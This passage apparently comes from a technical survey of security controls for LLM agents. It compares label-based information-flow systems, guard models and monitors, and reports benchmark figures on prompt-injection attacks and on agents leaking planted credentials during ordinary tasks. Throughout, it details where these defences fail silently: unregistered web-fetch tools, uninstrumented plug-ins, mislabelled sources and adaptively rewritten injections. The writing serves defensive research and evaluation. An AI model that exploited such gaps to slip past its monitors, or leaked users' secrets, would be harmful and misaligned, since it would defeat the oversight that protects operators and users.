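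*AgentKernel* (2026) describes a design that labels each item in memory separately instead of giving a whole session one label. This limits label creep, but the system can then miss an attack if it misidentifies an item's sources.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the right size for the labelled pieces as an open research problem for LLMs, whose context is one stream of tokens with no natural boundaries between sources. It suggests using boundaries that already exist, such as those between messages or between websites.

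The most direct test of finer placement is in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*. The researchers gave PACT the correct origin of every value and varied only how precisely it applied its rules:

| Precision of the check | Harmless tasks allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Whole call, fully trusted values only | 8.3% | 100% |
| One trust threshold for each type of tool | 58.3% | 100% |
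| A separate requirement for each argument's role | 100% | 100% |

Making PACT's policy more precise removed false positives and left the false negative rate at zero, whereas adding labels to SafeFlow reduced false negatives and added false positives. The results differ because PACT's coarsest policy blocks almost everything, so extra detail lets it make safe exceptions, while each label added to SafeFlow brings another rule for blocking.

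PACT's perfect scores also depend on correct labels. On 20 real tools, its automatic labelling correctly identified an argument's role 87.1% of the time and a value's origin 77.4% of the time. With the three models on which PACT blocked every attack in AgentDojo, it completed 38% to 46% of harmless tasks, compared with 29% to 31% for CaMeL. Finer checks still helped, but much less than in the controlled test.

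Systematic labelling errors harm PACT more than random ones. When the researchers mislabelled every destination, such as an email's recipient, as ordinary content, PACT blocked only 40% of attacks. When they instead mislabelled ordinary content as destinations, it allowed only 40% of harmless tasks. With half of the roles wrong at random, PACT still blocked 88% of attacks and allowed 72% of harmless tasks.

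Tests of guard models, which judge text against a written policy, come closer to SafeFlow's experiment because they vary the number of rules. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that its larger model judged 88.4% of cases correctly under policies of 51 to 100 rules, and identified exactly which rules were broken in 77.2%. The second score did not fall steadily as policies grew longer. But each range of policy lengths had its own examples with different content, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of rules from the effect of their content either.

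## Risks for which no label was registered

Dai and colleagues had to think of each risk before adding a label for it. SafeFlow's schema is closed while agents are running, so an administrator can register a new label only before a run starts. A risk can fall outside a closed schema in four ways, which lead to different errors.

### Four gaps and their errors

The LLM that annotates requests must choose from a list of allowed labels. None of the seven default labels covers payments. If only these are registered and the LLM returns `FINANCIAL_TRANSFER`, SafeFlow rejects the answer and holds any linked hard sink until the action has registered labels and evidence for its release. If the request was harmless, the hold is a false positive.

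If the LLM follows its instructions, it returns an empty list for a request that leads to a payment to a stranger, because no allowed label fits. An empty list is also the right answer for a harmless request, so no later stage can distinguish the two. If the administrator has mapped the payment tool as an ordinary write, it gets no hard-sink label either, and the payment goes through. This false negative is silent because nothing in the log looks unusual.

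Tools can also be missing from the policy. SafeFlow sorts tool calls into a few capabilities, such as retrieving, writing, sending and executing. It holds any call that it cannot yet classify. For example, it treats submitting a web form as mere reading only if a record shows that the form has no side effects. SafeFlow therefore holds even harmless calls to a new tool until someone registers the tool.

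Finally, SafeFlow cannot check a component that bypasses its wrapper, such as a plug-in that opens its own network connection.

| Gap | SafeFlow's response | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM returns a label outside the schema | Rejects the answer and holds any linked hard sink | False positive |
| No label describes the harm | None | Silent false negative |
| The tool has no approved mapping | Holds the call | False positive |
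| The component is not instrumented | None | Silent false negative |

A system fails closed if it refuses to act whenever it lacks the information to decide, which requires it to detect that something is missing. An unknown label name or an unmapped tool leaves a visible gap in the record. Failing closed cannot help with a harm that has no label, because every field in the record contains a valid value, or with an uninstrumented component, because it leaves no record.

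SafeFlow holds every payment while the payment tool has no mapping, so the gap is visible. If an administrator maps the tool as an ordinary write to stop the interruptions, SafeFlow lets harmful payments through without warning.

The protection against unknown label names also has a gap, because Dai and colleagues describe the hold only for hard sinks. If a payment is not a hard sink in the current schema, SafeFlow may reject the label `FINANCIAL_TRANSFER` without holding the payment. An administrator can still log the rejected names as candidates for new labels.

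Existing labels catch some harms that have no label of their own. SafeFlow's seven default labels don't include one for identifying people in anonymised records. But if an agent emails the identified records to someone, `EXTERNAL_SEND` applies, and SafeFlow holds the email until it has evidence that the task needs it and the recipient is authorised. The email is sent only if that evidence exists, as it might for a colleague who is entitled to the anonymised records but not to the names.

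### A guard that did not register web fetches

In *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an unregistered source affected a guard tested on agents that use several tool servers. The servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The benchmark measures how often an agent copies credentials to a new place during ordinary work, such as exporting an admin page to a file, with no attacker involved.

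Li and colleagues planted fake but realistic credentials in the test data and searched the agents' later tool calls for the same strings. They separated tasks that require a verbatim copy from tasks, such as writing a summary or report, where the agent could have left the credentials out. On the second kind, the five models they tested leaked credentials in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs. The leak rate depended heavily on the route, with GPT-5.4 leaking in 74.4% of all runs that moved data from a browser to local storage and in none of the runs where it merely worked near a secret.

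The guard blocks writes that contain values from registered sources. Li and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 387 combinations of task and test data. Credentials still leaked in 18 of the 39 browser-to-local cases (46.2%), but in none of the cases that tested the other eight mechanisms. In the main benchmark, the same model without the guard leaked credentials in 32 of those 39 cases.

In the 18 cases, credentials also entered through responses from a separate web-fetch tool, which the guard did not register as a source. An agent can often reach the same page through either the browser or the fetch tool. In one audit task, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened an internal site through the browser in one version of the test data and through the fetch tool in two others, so a guard that registers only the browser would cover one of those three runs.

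Li and colleagues do not say how many of the 18 leaks came through the fetch tool, so other weaknesses may have contributed. Repeating the 39 cases with the tool registered as a source would show how many of the leaks were due to the missing registration.

Li and colleagues have retracted the much stronger claims that an earlier version of the paper made for the guard. That version described a simulation that replayed the guard over all 3,615 runs of the main benchmark, and reported that unsafe writes fell to zero for four of the five models. It also claimed that blocking rates were similar across models and that the guard did not reduce usefulness on tasks where the agent could omit the credentials. The guard had actually run live, on only one model, and they found nothing in their data, analysis files or code history that reproduces the old figures.

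The remaining comparison also has serious limits. The share of unsafe runs was 40.1% without the guard and 4.7% with it, but Li and colleagues collected the two sets of runs three months apart with different versions of their code. The task wording also differed in 345 of the 387 pairs. Li and colleagues therefore call the result an observed difference rather than an estimate of the guard's effect.

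A smaller test with better controls covered only browser-to-local tasks, using identical prompts and collecting both sets of runs on the same day. With the guard, the unsafe share fell from 79.5% to 51.3% of 39 runs, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 11 to 49 percentage points. The guard blocked at least one write in 27 of the guarded runs, and credentials leaked in 20, so in at least eight runs the guard blocked one write but a credential leaked through another.

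The benchmark found these leaks because its detector searches for the planted strings wherever they came from, instead of relying on the guard's list of sources. A detector that counted only leaks from registered sources would have missed everything that entered through the fetch tool, making the guard look better than it was. Tests for unregistered risks need a measure of harm that is independent of the schema.

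The detector can also miss leaks, because it recognises only exact copies of a credential or of a long piece of it. Li and colleagues had an LLM read 150 of the 698 runs in which the agent had read sensitive data and the detector had found nothing. The LLM flagged 12 of the 150 (8.0%). Four of these revealed fragments of a credential, and eight named the type or location of a secret without its value.

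### Missing labels and missing rules in a simulation

Losing track of some labels may do less damage than lacking some rules. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated both failures with a fully compromised model, which always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a library. They scored each run by the worst action the defence failed to block, from 0 (none) to 10 (sending out confidential data), and averaged the scores.

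The table compares their strictest monitor alone with the same monitor plus human review. Label tracking triggers the review for some of the calls the monitor allows. In the two middle columns, each policy rule is present with the probability shown on the left. In the last two, the rules are complete and label tracking has that probability of working.

| Coverage | Rules missing: monitor alone | Rules missing: with review | Labels missing: monitor alone | Labels missing: with review |
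|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 60% | 3.21 | 2.17 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 40% | 5.32 | 4.43 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The monitor does not use labels to decide what to block, so losing them leaves its score at 0.69. Human review becomes less useful as labels disappear, but the monitor with review never does worse than the monitor alone. The monitor does depend on its rules. Losing a fifth of them more than doubles its harm score, and with no rules the score reaches the maximum, whether or not a person reviews some of the calls.

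These figures come from assumed models of the attacker, the label tracking and the reviewer, not from tests of a real agent. The simulation removes rules at random, whereas real gaps are likely to cluster around the harms that a policy's writers did not think of. For example, an organisation might have excellent rules for email and none for payments. The same overall coverage could then lead to much more or much less harm, depending on which actions the agent can take.

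The severity scale is another assumption, because it gives every action of the same tool the same score. A false entry in a pressure report therefore counts as 3, the same as any other unauthorised file write. An operator of industrial equipment might rate that entry far higher. This would raise even the residual of 0.69 at full coverage, since part of it comes from false but permitted reports.

### Partial labels for tools nobody has annotated

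Holding every call that involves an unannotated tool would interrupt a lot of harmless work. *APPA* describes a way to postpone the decision. Its labels normally consist of a list of permitted readers and a level of trust. When a tool has no annotation, the system does not guess a label for its results. It records the tool as an unresolved source, so the agent's state becomes a pair

(L, S),

where L is the label established so far and S is the set of unresolved sources. When the agent combines data from two places, the system joins the known labels in the usual restrictive way and merges the two sets of sources.

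Suppose the company's assistant looks up a supplier in the trusted register and then checks a delivery with a new tracking tool that nobody has annotated. S now contains the tracking tool. The assistant can still compare dates and draft notes. If it proposes a payment, the payment rule requires trusted data, so the system must resolve the source before the call can proceed.

The system uses a registered conversion to assign a concrete label to the tool's result. Each conversion has a preset limit on how permissive that label can be. If no conversion applies, or if the conversion fails, the system blocks the payment. In this example the block would be a false positive, but it would come later and happen less often than if the system had stopped the assistant as soon as it used the new tool.

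*APPA* proves that if every conversion returns a label at least as restrictive as a complete annotation would have given, any action that passes the check with partial labels would also pass with complete ones. Under this condition, leaving tools unannotated causes no extra false negatives. A conversion that wrongly labels the tracking data as trusted breaks the condition and can let a harmful payment through, up to its ceiling.

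The guarantee applies to tools that the system knows it has not labelled. It does not cover a wrongly annotated tool, because that tool never enters S. It also does not cover harms unrelated to readers or trust, such as assembling a profile of someone from facts that the recipient is allowed to see individually.

*APPA* reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, but its experiments tested the whole system. The only features removed to measure their contribution were the suggested remedies after a refusal and the isolated branches for reading untrusted data, so the result provides little evidence about partial labels. The runs also repeat only 44 task designs. Even if those were a random sample of possible tasks, no successful attacks in 44 would leave an upper confidence limit of 8.0% on the attack success rate.

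### Letting a language model label the tools

Another approach is to annotate new tools faster. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system in which an LLM assigns each tool five attributes and people check and correct them. The attributes are what the tool acts on (local, external or physical things), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its output may contain malicious content, and whether that output is private.

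Rules refer to these attributes rather than to particular tools. One rule blocks any write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity after the agent has read unfiltered external content. A new payment tool with the attributes "execute" and "high sensitivity" falls under this rule, although nobody wrote a rule about payments. Rules based on general attributes can therefore catch some harms that a list of specific risks would miss.

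Ji and colleagues labelled InjecAgent's 80 tools with this method and report that it kept manual work low and accuracy high. With the corrected labels, SEAgent stopped every attack in InjecAgent and AgentDojo, but those results do not show how it would perform on the LLM's labels alone. The errors in PACT's automatic labels, described earlier, suggest that the human corrections matter.

A single label can determine whether a defence produces a false positive or a false negative. SEAgent's only two false positives on a test of ordinary tool use came from its Wikipedia tool, whose output was labelled unfiltered. SEAgent blocked the agent when it tried to record health data or book an appointment after reading Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in practice. That would remove both false positives, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then plant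 an instruction there that the rule would miss.

SEAgent also fails open, because its engine allows any action that no rule matches. Suppose the LLM and the human checker both rate a tool for changing user permissions as low in sensitivity. The tool has a complete set of attributes, but no rule applies to it, so the call runs. SafeFlow would hold the tool if it had no mapping.

### Labels restored at the system boundary

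Neither of these methods helps with a component that the monitor cannot observe. The Kairos system (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026, *KAIROS*) reduces this gap by running the whole agent in a small virtual machine. Changes to the user's working files and almost all network traffic have to pass through a monitor outside the machine. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts written by the agent all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file operation or web request. The monitor would therefore be able to observe the plug-in with its own network connection. The main exception is traffic to the model provider, which Kairos logs and lets through.

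Kairos's monitor cannot follow data inside the agent, so it restores labels by comparing values. It records everything that trusted and sensitive sources send in. When the agent sends something out, the values that control the action, such as a recipient or a command, must match a trusted value, apart from differences in capitalisation and spacing. The monitor also searches the outgoing data for pieces of recorded secrets. If either check fails, Kairos postpones the action and refers it to a separate LLM or a person.

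The policy treats any source it does not mention as untrusted and public. This default fails closed for trust. An account number from a forged invoice matches no trusted value, so Kairos postpones the payment even without a label for payments. But the default fails open for secrecy. If nobody declared the customer database sensitive, Kairos treats its contents as public and may release them to a recipient that the user named. A declared secret can also lose its label if the agent moves the file before reading it or encodes the text.

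Hempel and colleagues measured the effect of refusing everything that the policy cannot approve. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, this strict setting completed 42.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 85.1% when an LLM decided the postponed cases. The attack success rate was 2.7% with the LLM and about the same without it.

The LLM is more vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. In a test with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, another model rewrote each injection over six rounds, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the LLM treated the document's instructions as the user's.

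These benchmarks use simulated tools, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to them through an adapter that reports each call by name. This setup tests the policy and the LLM's decisions, but not how well Kairos would assess the raw file operations and web requests of a real deployment.

### Estimating the remaining risk

An operator can estimate how a schema handles unregistered harms by removing one known class of harm, running attacks of that class, and restoring it before removing the next. Each removal includes the class's label and the patterns, tool mappings and rules that came with it, because a leftover rule could stop the attacks and make the schema look better than it is.

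The extra labels in SafeFlow's larger schemas would suit such a test. Dai and colleagues' own comparison of four and seven labels is less informative here because it does not show which labels were missing or which attacks got through.

In the following invented example, an operator has 40 attack tasks for each of five classes. The table shows how many succeed.

| Class | No defence | Label registered | Label removed |
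|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Permission changes | 28 | 4 | 12 |
| Public posts | 32 | 5 | 14 |
| Impersonation | 26 | 6 | 22 |
| Identifying anonymous people | 24 | 7 | 20 |
| Total (of 200) | 140 (70.0%) | 25 (12.5%) | 95 (47.5%) |

The defence lowers attack success by 57.5 percentage points when the labels are registered and by 22.5 points when the relevant label is removed, so the rest of the schema provides about 39% of the protection. Permission changes and public posts benefit most from the rest of the schema, perhaps because the labels for privileged commands and external sending cover similar actions. Payments get almost no protection from the other labels.

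If a share u of real attacks belongs to unregistered classes, the overall attack success rate is

ASR = (1 − u) × ASR with labels + u × ASR without labels.

This gives 0.9 × 12.5% + 0.1 × 47.5% = 16.0% for u = 10%, and 23.0% for u = 30%. An ordinary test, in which every attack has a registered label, would give 12.5% in both cases.

The estimate of 47.5% is less certain than you would expect from 200 attacks. The Wilson interval of 41% to 54% applies only to further attacks of the same five kinds. The operator wants to know about other kinds of harm, and for that question the sample size is five, with rates between 30% and 67.5%. An interval based on the spread of those five rates runs from 29% to 66%.

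The operator should also run the harmless tasks each time a label is removed, because its removal can lower the false positive rate. The results then show the false positives the label causes as well as the attacks it prevents. It is also useful to log why each attack failed. If many failed only because the LLM returned the deleted label's name and SafeFlow rejected it, the protection depends on the LLM's prior knowledge of that risk.

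The test cannot reveal harms that nobody has imagined, because someone has to know about a class to remove it. The people who wrote the other labels probably had the same list in mind, so unforeseen harms may have less in common with those labels than the removed classes do. If so, 47.5% is too low. A fairer test would freeze the schema on a certain date and use types of incident reported afterwards.

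The test cannot measure u either. An attacker who studies the schema will choose its weakest point, so u could approach 100%, and the relevant rate would then be the 67.5% for payments, not the average. Past incidents give a rough value of u for less determined attackers, but the record includes only incidents that somebody noticed. It will tend to undercount unregistered harms because the defence does not report them.
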